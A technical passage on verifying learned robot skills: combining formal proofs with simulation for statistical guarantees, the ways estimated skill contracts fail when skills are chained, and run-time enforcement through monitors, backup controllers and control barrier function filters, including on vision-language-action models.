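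In the first case study, a car must keep more than 5 m from the car in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's specification applies if the other car is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser's applies in weather without rain or snow. When both apply, the radar and laser readings are within 10 cm of the truth, so the median is too, whatever the camera reads. A Lean proof of this covers 35% of the simulated scenes. The tool can therefore count these scenes as successes and simulate only the other 65%.

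After eight hours, this combined approach guaranteed that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the perception system in all scenes for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%. Both bounds have a confidence of 99.8% and assume that the brakes work as specified with a probability of at least 99%. The combined approach took 15 minutes to exceed the bound that testing alone reached in eight hours.

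The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. Testing alone ran 1,752 simulations without a violation, which guarantees 99.61% reliability at 99.9% confidence, consistent with the $7/n$ rule. With the combined approach, the tool ran 1,738 simulations, also without a violation, and counted another 1,980 scenes that the proof covered, for a total of 3,718 and a guarantee of 99.81%. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the Lean proofs for the car by hand, while Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Using Claude Code does not weaken the result, because the tool that ran the simulations also generates the statements to prove, and Lean checks every proof.

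The guarantees apply to the simulated systems, and the researchers leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The proofs also depend on the sensor specifications, which the tool's report lists as assumptions.

The gain was modest in both cases because the proofs covered only about a third of the scenes in one and half in the other. The gain grows quickly as coverage widens. Suppose a skill needs 150,000 clean runs and a proof covers 99% of its start conditions. An engineer can then draw 150,000 random starts and run only the 1,500 or so that the proof does not cover. At 16 seconds per run, this would cut the four weeks of driving in the corridor to less than seven hours.

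## How an estimated invariant fails inside a composed plan

Engineers use test runs to estimate a skill's invariant and the rate at which the skill violates it. That rate applies to runs like the tests. In a plan, the skill starts wherever the previous skill stopped, and it runs because a planner chose it over other skills. The robot may also have a retrained network or worn wheels since the tests. Any of these changes can push the true violation rate far above the estimate, even if the engineers made no mistake in testing.

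### A new entry distribution

Suppose 2% of a skill's test starts lie in one small part of $P$, where half of all runs violate the invariant, and runs from elsewhere never do. The violation rate in testing is then about 1%, but if the previous skill in a plan always ends in that part, the skill's rate in the plan is 50%.

Engineers can limit the damage if they know how far the starts have moved. Let $v(s)$ be the violation rate from start state $s$, and let $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ be the densities of start states in the tests and in the plan. If $q(s) \le k\,p(s)$ everywhere, then

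$$\int q(s)\,v(s)\,ds \ \le\ k \int p(s)\,v(s)\,ds,$$

so the violation rate in the plan is at most $k$ times the rate in the tests. In the example $k$ is 50, and the bound is exact. If the tests spread their starts evenly over $P$ and the plan spreads them evenly over the middle third of one variable's range, $k$ is only 3. With six variables, each confined to its middle third, $k$ is 729, and even a test rate of 0.3% gives no useful bound. If the plan starts the skill somewhere the tests never did, no finite $k$ exists.

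Another approach is to learn how success depends on the start state. In *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2023) train an "initiation value function" that predicts the probability that an option will reach its goal from a given state. They train it step by step, like a safety critic, but to predict success instead of safety. A state on a failed run can still get a high estimate if other runs passed through it and succeeded.

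In simulation, a robot arm had to open a door, flip a lever and move a slider, with 250 possible starting poses for each task. On the lever and the slider, only a version that combined the value function with a classifier consistently learned policies that succeeded more than half the time. But an engineer can't use the learned set as the precondition $P$ in a contract, because it includes states that a precondition should leave out. Bagaria and colleagues deliberately add states that the robot has rarely tried, or where its policy is still changing, because otherwise the robot would never practise there.

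### Starts that satisfy the precondition on paper

A starting state can also be new to the policy without violating any written condition. *BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a skill that moves a bowl to a cabinet. Its precondition covers the bowl's position but not its contents. If the previous skill has put a potato in the bowl, the precondition still holds, but the camera images no longer resemble the training images. Yang and colleagues call this observation space shift.

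In one study, 44 simulated tasks of one skill each were copied with one irrelevant change to the scene. Average performance fell by 67%, 35%, 34% and 54% for the four learning methods tested. The study also introduced a program that can generate up to 1,727 altered tasks, but training on a larger and more varied set of demonstrations did not solve the problem. $P$ is too wide for these policies. Adding "the bowl is empty" to $P$ would make the contract more accurate, but it would also forbid every plan that fills the bowl before the skill runs.

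Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, measured the effect in chains of three skills from the same benchmark. They concentrated on the ten worst of 20 chains. In these, 88.5% of runs completed the first skill, 34.3% the first two, and 7.6% all three. Started from their usual states, the same skills succeeded 79% of the time on average. Three such skills with independent failures would complete 49% of chains, and even if no two failures ever coincided, they would complete 37%. The result is lower than either, so the 79% no longer applies inside the chain. (Over all 20 chains, 28.6% of runs completed all three skills.)

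To find the cause, the researchers used the simulator to put parts of the scene back where the next skill expected them.

| What the simulator put back | Runs that completed all three skills |
|---|---|
| nothing | 9.8% |
| the arm | 13.2% |
| the arm and the drawers | 21.2% |
| the arm and the objects the next skill doesn't handle | 26.8% |
| everything | 51.8% |

The arm's position made little difference, and the next skill's object was typically within 1 cm of its usual place. Most of the drop in task completion came from open drawers and displaced objects, which a person writing the precondition would probably omit as irrelevant. These figures are for completed tasks, so they measure how often skills reach $Q$, not how often they leave $I$.

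Skills can leave behind motion as well as objects. *UniCross* (2026) describes a policy for a robot hand that grasps an object and immediately moves it elsewhere. Leftover motion from the grasp disturbs the move, and success drops slightly for some small objects. A postcondition that restricts positions but not speeds would miss this motion. *Long-VLA* (2025) reports that a large model that takes camera images and written instructions also succeeds less often on individual tasks when they follow one another without a reset.

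### Training skills to fit together

Engineers can train the next skill to start from more states or train the previous skill to end in fewer. According to *LodeStar* (2025), existing methods of both kinds usually need a lot of practice runs, annotated demonstrations or heavy computation.

For a short chain of skills in a fixed order, training each skill from a wider range of starting states can be enough. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it. After training each skill, they ran it 500 times, saved the state at the end of every successful run, and trained the next skill from those states. They repeated the procedure with 15 random seeds and tested each chain 30 times.

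| Skill | Success alone | Success in the chain, once the earlier skills had succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| Grasp | 94.0% | 91.2% |
| Lift | 98.7% | 98.5% |

The three rates in the last column multiply to the chain's measured success rate, 85.8%. Nouri and colleagues then trained a fourth skill that stacks the cube on another, again starting from the states where lifting had ended. It succeeded in 83.6% of the runs that reached it, and the first three skills needed no retraining. But they measured all these rates for only one order of skills and leave other orders to future work.

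This method can fail on longer chains. A skill that learns to start from more states often ends in more states too, so the next skill has to start from an even wider set, and this growth continues along the chain. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) also restricts the states where each skill ends. It trains a discriminator network $D_{i+1}$ to tell apart states from which skill $i+1$ has succeeded and states where skill $i$ ends. Skill $i$ then gets an extra reward proportional to $D_{i+1}(s)$ when it finishes in state $s$, so it learns to end in states from which skill $i+1$ can succeed.

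A simulated arm used the method to assemble two pieces of IKEA furniture, each with four skills. The method raised the rate of complete assemblies from 59% to 87% for a table and from 0% to 56% for a chair, compared with widening the starts alone. With widening alone, the arm learned the first three steps of the chair but never the last. The comparison used exact positions for every piece and one fixed order, and the arm returned to the same pose after each step. The extra reward makes bad end states less common but does not establish $Q_i \subseteq P_{i+1}$.

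In a library for many tasks, nobody knows in advance which skill will come next. Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, therefore train each skill against an adversary that picks the hardest successor. If a skill ends in state $s$, its final reward includes

$$\min_{\sigma'} V(s, \sigma'),$$

where $V(s,\sigma')$ is the reward the robot can expect from $s$ if skill $\sigma'$ comes next, followed by the worst later choices.

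One test used a series of identical rooms with exits on the left, on the right and at the top. Skills trained only to reach an exit sometimes went through the left half of it, which made the right-hand exit of the next room hard to reach. Adding such states to the starting states used in training did not produce skills that could complete long sequences, because the earlier skills kept ending in bad states. Training against the adversary worked better, both on sequences of five rooms and on race tracks of 25 segments with the simulated F1/10 car. The method considers the worst order of skills but averages over everything else, so it gives no violation rate for a contract. The set of skills must also be complete before training, since a new skill could be a harder successor than any the existing skills were trained for.

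### The planner selects for error

Suppose a library has 100 skills, each with a true violation rate of 5%, and engineers test each skill in 20 runs. By chance, about 36 skills show no violations, 38 show one, 19 show two and the rest show more. The measured rates range from 0% to 15% or higher, although all the skills are equally reliable. A planner that minimises estimated risk chooses from the 36 skills with no observed violations. It calculates a risk of zero for a plan of ten such skills, but the true risk of at least one violation is 40% if violations are independent.

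Confidence bounds have the same problem if they aren't adjusted for how the planner chose the skill. Suppose 100 skills each violate their contracts in 20% of runs, and each is tested in 20 runs. There is a 69% chance that at least one skill completes all 20 without a violation. If the planner picks that skill, the ordinary 95% bound puts its violation rate at no more than 14%. The usual correction for testing many skills still works, but it has to count every skill the planner could have chosen, including those it rejected. The bound for 20 clean runs then rises to 32%, which is valid but too loose to be much use.

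The effect is just as strong when engineers set the invariant from the runs themselves. Suppose they record 20 runs of each of 100 equally good driving skills, and set each skill's limit at the largest distance from the centre line in its runs. On average, a new run has a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of exceeding its skill's limit. But a planner that has to pass through a narrow gap chooses the skill with the narrowest limit, which is the one whose recorded runs happened to drift least. There is a 69% chance that more than a fifth of that skill's new runs will exceed its limit.

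As in the labyrinth experiments, selection can start during training, when a lucky evaluation ends the training. Nouri and colleagues stopped training a skill once it had succeeded in at least 29 of 30 runs in three evaluations in a row. In the later tests, the grasping skills averaged 94.0% success, and one of the reaching skills succeeded only 80% of the time on its own. The stopping rule may explain the drop, though different test positions for the cube may also have contributed.

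The best remedy is to run the chosen skills again. In the first example, 20 fresh runs of each of the ten skills would show about ten violations in total, correcting the overly optimistic estimate. The planner then has to accept or reject the plan as a whole, because replacing the skills that did badly while keeping the old results for the others would select for luck again.

How much this matters depends on how much the skills' true violation rates differ. If half of the library has a violation rate of 1% and the other half 20%, about 41 of the 50 good skills will show a clean record, and on average fewer than one of the 50 bad skills will. Choosing a skill with a clean record is then sensible, although the planner should still not treat its risk as zero.

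### Visited states are not an inductive invariant

A natural estimate of a skill's execution invariant is the set of states the skill visits in its test runs. This set is rarely closed under the dynamics, because each run covers only one series of disturbances, and another series could have taken the skill out of the set.

In the skill "straight", the robot's distance from the centre line shrinks to 0.8 of its value at each step, and wheel slip then moves the robot by up to 1 cm. Suppose 100 runs from the centre line all stay within 3 cm. Five consecutive maximum slips in the same direction would still carry the robot to 3.4 cm. If the policy steers the same way beyond 3 cm as it does within it, the robot never gets further than 5 cm from the centre line. But a network trained on those runs has no data beyond 3 cm. If it commands no sideways motion there, the slips add up uncorrected, and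 another 17 maximum slips in the same direction would take the robot out of its 20 cm lane. The test data could not reveal this failure because no run went beyond 3 cm.

Drawing a simple shape around the visited states makes the problem worse by including states that no run visited. If the visited states of a robot with six state variables fill a ball, the smallest box around the ball has more than 12 times its volume, so about 92% of the box is unvisited. Most of that unvisited volume is in the corners, where several variables are extreme at once. The box's violation rate may still be correct for complete runs from the tested starts, but a planner cannot infer from it that the skill can safely restart from an arbitrary state in the box, for instance after an interruption.

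Wagh and colleagues show that a policy can fail abruptly outside its training data, though in their experiments the unfamiliar states came from a previous skill rather than a rare disturbance. A Diffusion Policy, a newer type of network trained on the same demonstrations, succeeded in up to 70% of runs from the usual starts and in none from the states the previous skills left behind. Additional training from such states raised the share of completed chains only from 7.6% to 11.4%, and ten times as many demonstrations from the same source raised it only to 11.7%.

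Returning the scene to familiar states worked better. A monitor estimates from camera images how far the current skill has progressed. If progress stalls, a learned skill returns the drawers to their usual positions, and the original skill tries again. Together with the additional training, this raised the share of completed chains to 26.5%, compared with 12.9% when the original skills were given the same extra time and attempts.

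Such a recovery skill has the same role as "recentre" in the driving example, and it needs its own contract covering states outside the estimated invariant. It can also undo useful work. In one chain, where the next skill operates a drawer itself, restoring the drawer reduced success from 32% to 21%. A similar skill for loose objects succeeded 65% of the time on its own, but only about 10% of chains finished when it was included.

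If engineers have a model of the robot, they can instead treat the visited states as a first guess, enlarge the set and prove that no step leads out of it. Ivanov and colleagues did something similar with the start and end regions on their race tracks. Engineers usually lack such a model for a policy that works from camera images.

### Shared causes

Multiplying success rates assumes either that failures are independent or that each rate holds whatever happened earlier in the plan. Measured averages guarantee neither. Suppose ten skills each fail in 5% of runs. If their failures are independent, a plan that needs all ten fails 40% of the time. If a single camera fault causes every failure, the skills all fail in the same runs, and the plan fails only 5% of the time. If no two skills ever fail in the same run, the plan fails 50% of the time. For skills with failure rates $p_1, \dots, p_n$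 in the plan,

$$\max_i p_i \ \le\ \Pr[\text{at least one fails}] \ \le\ \sum_i p_i.$$

A shared cause thus makes a sequence safer than the product suggests, but it makes a set of backups less safe. Suppose the robot has three ways to grasp a cup, each with a 5% failure rate. If the failures are independent, all three fail in about one run in 8,000. If a fault in a shared camera causes every failure, all three fail in one run in 20, which is 400 times as often. Without evidence about the causes, the only safe upper bound on the probability that all three fail is the failure rate of the most reliable one.

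Retries are the most common kind of backup, but Wagh and colleagues found that they can add little. From a usual start, one attempt at a skill succeeded 35% of the time and at least one of eight attempts always succeeded, which is close to the 97% expected if attempts were independent. From a state left behind by previous skills, all eight attempts failed, and the open drawer was present in each.

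A monitor can miss the same failures as the skill it checks. When researchers moved their progress monitor to a real arm with one external camera, it caught half of the failures and raised a false alarm in 26% of the successful runs. Over 45 trials, they could not distinguish this performance from guessing. When the gripper missed an object, the arm often continued with the placing motion, so the run looked normal on camera. The researchers recommend adding a sensor in the gripper, which would detect an empty grasp directly.

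Shared causes also weaken the evidence from tests. Suppose a skill always fails in fog, which occurs on one day in 20, and engineers make 1,000 test runs over ten days. There is a 60% chance that none of those days is foggy. In that case, the 1,000 clean runs support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, while the true rate over the year is 5%. For causes that last all day, the number of independent tests is closer to ten than to 1,000.

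The training run can itself be a shared cause of failures. Nouri and colleagues also trained single networks for the whole task of picking up the cube, again with 15 random seeds. These networks succeeded 91.4% of the time on average, but one never succeeded and the other 14 averaged about 98%. Since a robot runs only one network, its owner needs to know whether that network is one that always fails, which the average over seeds doesn't show.

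Once engineers know a shared cause of failure, they can test under it separately, as Watson and colleagues did with bright and dark images, and include the result in $A$. Using sensors that work on different principles also helps, but the gain is easy to overestimate. If a camera and a laser scanner each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million runs. But if one in ten camera failures has a cause that also disables the scanner, such as a power fault, they fail together once in 10,000 runs. By the $3/n$ rule, engineers would need about three million runs without a joint failure to confirm the one-in-a-million figure by testing the pair.

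### Outdated contracts

The estimated violation rate depends on the network's weights, tyre wear and the camera angle, none of which appear in the conditions $P$, $I$ and $Q$. After an update or a repair, the contract is unchanged, and the planner keeps using it.

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) explain that an engineer establishes a guarantee for a model of the system and a set of stored material, such as training data and calibration logs. The guarantee carries over to the real system in its real surroundings only if the assumptions connecting these to the model and stored material hold. One such assumption is that the data in operation follow the same distribution as the stored data. If that stops being true, the confidence level from conformal prediction is no longer reliable, even if the calculation was correct.

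A review of 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and run-time checks found 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees. Each assumption received one or more labels for its subject. Modelling labels, such as those for how a paper simplifies the system, made up 53.8% of the total. Sensing and perception labels together made up only 8.5%, and assumptions about neural networks were rare, even in papers whose systems contained such networks. Many safety guarantees held only for a particular set of start states.

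Li and colleagues labelled the papers by hand, and they note that page limits may explain some of the omissions. Still, nobody maintaining a contract will think to check an unstated assumption after replacing a camera. Li and colleagues recommend that authors state the start set and the limits on sensor noise, delay and missing data, and report how tightening or loosening these limits changes the result. A skill contract should also list the network version and test dates.

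Retraining is the most common change. When Bagaria and colleagues trained options and their start sets together, an ordinary classifier became less accurate over time because it kept rejecting start states from which the policy had failed in early runs, even after the policy improved. They therefore weight each recorded run using the current value function $V$. A success from state $s$ gets the weight $V(s)$ and a failure gets $1 - V(s)$, so an old failure gets a weight of only 0.1 if the policy now has an estimated 90% chance of success from there.

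In that case the outdated set was too small, which wastes opportunities but does no harm. A network can also get worse in one region while it improves in another, and then the outdated set is too large. One variant of the method always gives past successes full weight, on the grounds that policies usually improve with training. This assumption is reasonable for exploration, but an engineer maintaining a safety contract can't rely on it.

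Retraining one skill can also invalidate the estimate for the next one. If a new version of "turn" ends 2 cm further to the left, the entry distribution of "straight" changes, so the old violation rate of "straight" no longer applies to the plan, even though the skill itself has not changed. Engineers then have to test either every skill that may follow the new one or the whole plan.

Counting violations in operation reveals large changes quickly, but takes longer for very reliable skills. If a skill's violation rate rises from 0.3% to 3%, there is a 95% chance of at least one violation in the next 100 runs. If the contract allows a rate of 0.002% and the true rate rises tenfold to 0.02%, the same chance of at least one violation requires about 15,000 runs.

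### The same failures in a proof

A proof covers every starting state in $P$ and every disturbance in $A$, so it avoids most of these failures if its model is correct, but all of them can return if the model is wrong.

| Failure | Proof with a correct model | Proof with a wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| New entry distribution | does not occur if each $Q$ lies inside the next $P$ | occurs if the model omits something the previous skill changes, such as the contents of a bowl |
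| Selection for error | does not occur, since the proof has no sampling error | occurs if the planner favours skills with optimistic models |
| Set not closed | does not occur for a proved inductive invariant | occurs when a real disturbance exceeds the modelled limit |
| Shared causes | the proof covers the worst combination that $A$ allows | one wrong sensor model can invalidate many proofs at once |
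| Outdated contract | a retrained network needs a new proof | wear or a new environment makes the model wrong without any warning |

A planner can select a skill because the model behind its proof omits a physical effect, and more test runs would not prevent this. Suppose two engineers prove contracts for equally good driving skills, but only one includes wheel slip in the model. The proof without slip gives a narrower invariant, so a planner looking for a way through a tight gap chooses that skill.

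In the 2019 racing-car experiments, all seven verified controllers relied on the same flawed model of the laser scanner, but shiny surfaces made only two of them crash in most runs. A shared modelling error therefore does not have to make every controller fail.

Proofs have an advantage when a skill changes. If the retrained "turn" still satisfies its old contract, the proof for "straight" remains valid no matter where in $Q$ the new turn ends, because it does not depend on how often each starting state occurs. The engineers have to repeat only the proof for "turn".

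## Enforcing a contract while the skill runs

A monitor that runs alongside a skill can check the contract at every step and intervene before the robot breaks it. If the monitor can override every command, engineers need a proof about only the monitor and the controller that takes over, not the neural network. The simplest monitors only end a skill after its invariant has become false.

### ONERA's skill language

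ONERA's *Robot Skill Language* describes a robot by its resources and its skills. A resource is a small state machine, such as motor power that is either on or off. Preconditions and invariants are formulas over the current states of the resources. Pelletier, Lesire and colleagues (2022), in *A Petri Net Generation Tool for the Verification of Skillset-based Autonomous Systems*, used the language on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Spot's movement skill, `go_to`, has these parts:

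| Part of `go_to` | Content |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | the robot is in automatic mode, its motors have power, and its control mode is "idle" |
| Effect at the start | control mode becomes "busy" |
| Invariants | the robot is in automatic mode and its motors have power |
| Effect of success, failure or interruption | control mode becomes "idle" |

When a planner requests a skill, the software checks the preconditions. It then runs a validation function, which engineers write for conditions that resources can't express, such as a limit on the requested flying height. If both checks pass, it applies the start effects and monitors the invariants. If an invariant becomes false, the software stops the skill at once and runs a function that engineers wrote for that case. Stopping one skill can change a resource that another running skill needs, so the software rechecks all invariants until no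 further skill stops.

Pelletier and colleagues' tool, SkiNet, translates such a description into a Petri net, a model in which tokens mark the state of every resource and skill. Model checkers can then search every sequence of events. In the model, ending a skill whose invariant is broken takes priority over all other events. Otherwise an operator could restore the power before the skill ended, and the violation would go undetected.

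SkiNet found a mistake in Spot's description. If the operator switched to manual mode during `go_to`, the broken invariant ended the skill, but nothing set the control mode back to "idle". Every skill needs an idle control mode to start, so none could run again. An ordinary deadlock check had missed this because the operator could still switch modes and power indefinitely. The check that found it tests whether, from every reachable state, some sequence of events leads to the skill running. The fix was to make a broken invariant also set the control mode to "idle". All the checks on this example take less than a minute, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of resources and skills.

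SkiNet models only the layer that starts and stops skills, not the code inside them. In *Cross-Layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems*, Raïs, Brunel and colleagues (2024) give an example of a property that depends on that code. Their robot has a `goto` skill, a battery and no way to recharge, so it should not be able to run `goto` infinitely often. A model checker rejects this property if the model lets the skill's code do anything, because the battery then never has to run down.

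The paper offers two remedies. The first adds distance and battery level to the model, with each metre using two units of charge, and the property then holds. The second keeps the simple model and proves the weaker statement that if the battery eventually stays critical, `goto` eventually stops running for good. This keeps the search small, but it assumes the battery discharges, which needs its own evidence. Proving that either model matches the robot's actual code remains future work.

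### Stopping distance

Ending a skill when its invariant fails works well if the invariant concerns a resource such as automatic mode. Once an operator takes over, the danger comes from the skill's further commands, and ending the skill stops them. But ending the skill when "the robot does not touch the wall" becomes false is too late to prevent the contact, because the robot has already touched the wall.

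An earlier alarm helps only if the robot still has room to stop. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at $v = 2$ m/s and can brake at $a = 2$ m/s². Its braking distance is $v^2/2a = 1$ m. If $\delta = 0.25$ s pass between the sensor reading and the moment the brakes act, it travels another 0.5 m. The alarm therefore has to go off at a distance of at least

$$v\delta + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 \text{ m}.$$

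| Distance from the wall at the alarm | Speed on reaching the wall |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 1.25 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0 |

The required distance depends on the environment assumption $A$ and on what the network may do during the delay. If the network can still accelerate the robot at 1 m/s², the robot needs 1.8 m. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, it needs 2.5 m. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, they cover another 1.9 m before it stops, so the alarm has to go off at 3.4 m.

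### Backup controllers

A program can therefore protect the execution invariant $I$ only by keeping the robot's state within a smaller set. Let $\pi_b$ be a backup controller, such as full braking. The recoverable set $K$ contains every state from which $\pi_b$ keeps the robot in $I$ from then on, for every behaviour of the surroundings that $A$ allows. In the braking example without the delay, $K$ contains the states where the distance to the wall is at least $v^2/2a$.

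At each step, the program predicts where the network's command could take the robot. If

$$f(s, \pi(s), w) \in K \quad \text{for every } w \text{ that } A \text{ allows},$$

the robot executes the command. Otherwise the backup controller takes over for that step. A backup run that starts in $K$ stays in $I$, and so does the rest of the run from its second state, so that state is also in $K$. The next state is therefore in $K$ whichever controller acts. If the precondition $P$ lies inside $K$, the robot never leaves $K$, and so never leaves $I$.

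This makes $K$ an inductive invariant of the combined controller, whatever the network does. The set of states from which the corridor robot could still stop in its lane was only a candidate invariant because staying in it depended on the network braking, but here the backup controller brakes. Engineers who can't compute $K$ exactly can guard any smaller set that the robot can't leave under the backup controller.

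The drawback is that the network has full control until the last moment, when it loses all of it. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compared filters on a real arm handling a bag. Without a filter, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled it. A switching filter kept the bag lowest but allowed very little movement along the table.

### Control barrier function filters

A filter can also correct the network's command by degrees. It needs a control barrier function $h$, which is positive on the safe side and so corresponds to $-B$ for the barrier certificates that engineers use in offline proofs. At every step the filter solves

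$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - \pi(s)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(s,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(s),$$

where $U$ contains the commands the motors can carry out and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the network's. The constraint lets $h$ fall quickly when the margin is large and not at all when the margin is zero. For many robots $\dot h$ depends linearly on the command, and the problem is then a small quadratic program that a computer can solve within a millisecond.

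Suppose the filter limits the robot's speed $u$ towards the wall and uses the distance $d$ as $h$. Then $\dot h = -u$, and the constraint becomes $u \le \alpha d$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the filter leaves a network's command of 2 m/s unchanged when the robot is more than 2 m from the wall. It allows at most 1 m/s at 1 m and 0.5 m/s at 0.5 m, so the robot slows smoothly and never touches the wall.

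Slowing this way requires a deceleration of $\alpha u$, which at the 2 m mark is 2 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver. With $\alpha = 4$, the filter does nothing until the robot is 0.5 m from the wall and then requires 8 m/s². Even with full braking, the robot hits the wall at 1.4 m/s. The distance alone is a poor choice of $h$ because it ignores how far the robot travels while braking. The function $h = d - v^2/2a$ subtracts this stopping distance, and its safe set is $K$. Full braking keeps $h$ constant, so a permitted command always exists.

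Chauhan and Garg (2026), in *BarrierFormer*, call filters of this kind myopic because a command can satisfy the constraint now and still lead to a state where no command does. They define a control barrier function as having a permitted command at every state in its safe set, so the problem arises when engineers use a function, such as plain distance, that doesn't meet this definition for their robot. The problem is common because finding a function that does is difficult for a robot with many joints and tight motor limits.

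### When no command is permitted

In such a state the optimisation problem has no solution, and the filter returns no command, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains. The usual remedy is a slack variable $\xi \ge 0$, which lets the filter break the safety constraint at a price while the motor limits stay fixed. For the robot and the wall, the filter then minimises

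$$(u - 2)^2 + \lambda \xi^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u \le \alpha d + \xi.$$

This filter always returns a command, but it breaks the constraint even when it doesn't have to. At the wall, where $d = 0$, the optimum is $u = \xi = 2/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 99$, the robot pushes into the wall at 2 cm/s, although it could stand still. A larger $\lambda$ reduces this speed but never to zero. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes slack as turning strict safety into a penalty that engineers have to tune and monitor. A filter with slack therefore doesn't guarantee $I$ unless engineers show that the slack is always zero or leave a margin that covers it.

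For simple systems, engineers can check in advance that the filter will always have a solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does this with linear programs when linear formulas describe both the robot and its safety limits. One example is a double integrator, a point whose acceleration the controller sets, much like the braking robot.

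### Filters on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Nobody can verify such a network as a whole, which makes it a natural candidate for a filter. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built one called AEGIS:

1. A second model, which reads images and text, names the object most likely to be in the way.
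2. A detector finds that object in the camera image, and depth readings give its position in space.
3. The program draws one ellipsoid around the object and another around the robot's hand.
4. A barrier function filter keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

The filter itself takes 0.36 milliseconds per step. In 1,600 simulated episodes with added obstacles, it raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%, or from 18.7% to 77.9% when the hand could move but not rotate. The task success rate also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5% with rotation, because the unfiltered arm often knocked obstacles over and then couldn't reach its target. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

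Hu and colleagues prove that the hand never touches the obstacle if the program picks the right object and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. About three in ten episodes still contained a collision. The program sometimes picked the wrong object or misjudged its position. To remove noise, it also discards the 20% of measured points furthest from the object's centre, which can cut off real parts of the object. The filter guards only the hand, so the rest of the arm can still hit something. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) extends filtering to several links of the arm.

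In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a similar filter on a real arm that had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. The arm hit the obstacle every time without the filter, but had no collisions in 240 filtered runs with familiar kinds of obstacles. By the $3/n$ rule, this supports an upper bound of about 1.2% on the collision rate in such runs.

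But avoiding the obstacle often left the arm in positions the model had never seen in training, and the model then failed the task. The researchers therefore gave the models 150 additional demonstrations of one of three kinds: the direct path, varied paths without an obstacle, or several ways round an obstacle. The table shows the share of runs that completed the task. Without a filter, every completed run included a collision.

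| Model and task | No filter, direct paths | Filter, direct paths | Filter, varied paths | Filter, ways round an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

π0.5 still needed the filter after training on demonstrations with varied paths. Without it, the model avoided the obstacle in 80% of runs on the sponge task, but in only 50% when the obstacle was unfamiliar.

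A filtered skill is in effect a new skill. Its contract can keep the old $I$, but a success rate measured without the filter is weak evidence of how often the filtered skill reaches $Q$. A proof of arrival for the network alone doesn't apply either, because the filter changes the commands on which the proof depends. Engineers have to test or prove arrival again with the filter on.

Chauhan and Garg run the robot without a filter. During training, a program computes corrections that satisfy the barrier condition over the next six steps, and the network learns to imitate them. In simulation, the trained network kept a double integrator free of collisions in all 96 runs, a car in 97.9% and a small drone in 94.8%. It needs about 5 microseconds per command, compared with several milliseconds for a controller that optimises over future steps while the robot moves. Because no filter corrects the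 network's remaining mistakes, its contract is again only an estimate.

### Pre-VLA

Some run-time checks are neural networks. In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one to judge each group of five actions before a simulated arm executes it. If the checker's confidence is below a threshold, the vision-language-action model proposes another group. After five rejections, the arm executes the one of the five proposals that the checker predicts will turn out best.

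In tests, the checker passed 2.0% of invalid action groups and rejected 4.9% of valid ones. It raised the average success rate across four sets of tasks from 30.79% to 37.62%. Picking a proposal at random brought no consistent gain, so the improvement came from how the checker chose among proposals, not from having more of them.

The method does not enforce a contract. The labels "valid" and "invalid" come from another learned network's estimate of how well the actions serve the task, with a penalty for actions shortly before a failure, so a group labeled "valid" need not stay in any particular set $I$. The checker is switched off for the first 20 steps. Since the arm has no backup controller, it still acts when the checker has rejected every proposal. Even with a 2% error rate, if the model proposes ten invalid groups in a run and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one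 passes is 18%.

The checker also slows the robot. The average time per step rose from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds, mostly because of the additional proposals. A robot driving at 2 m/s would cover 2.2 m in 1.10 seconds, more than its stopping distance in the braking example. A learned check like this can help an arm succeed at its task more often, but engineers would still need a fast filter behind it to protect the invariant.

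### Stalling

A filter that works perfectly can keep the robot in $I$ forever while the robot never reaches $Q$. Suppose a robot has to reach a point 1 m behind a long, straight barrier, and its network always commands motion straight towards that point. Near the barrier, the filter removes the part of the command that points into it, and the remaining part moves the robot along the barrier towards the place directly opposite the goal. There the remaining part is zero, so the robot stops, and if someone pushes it to one side, it slides back.

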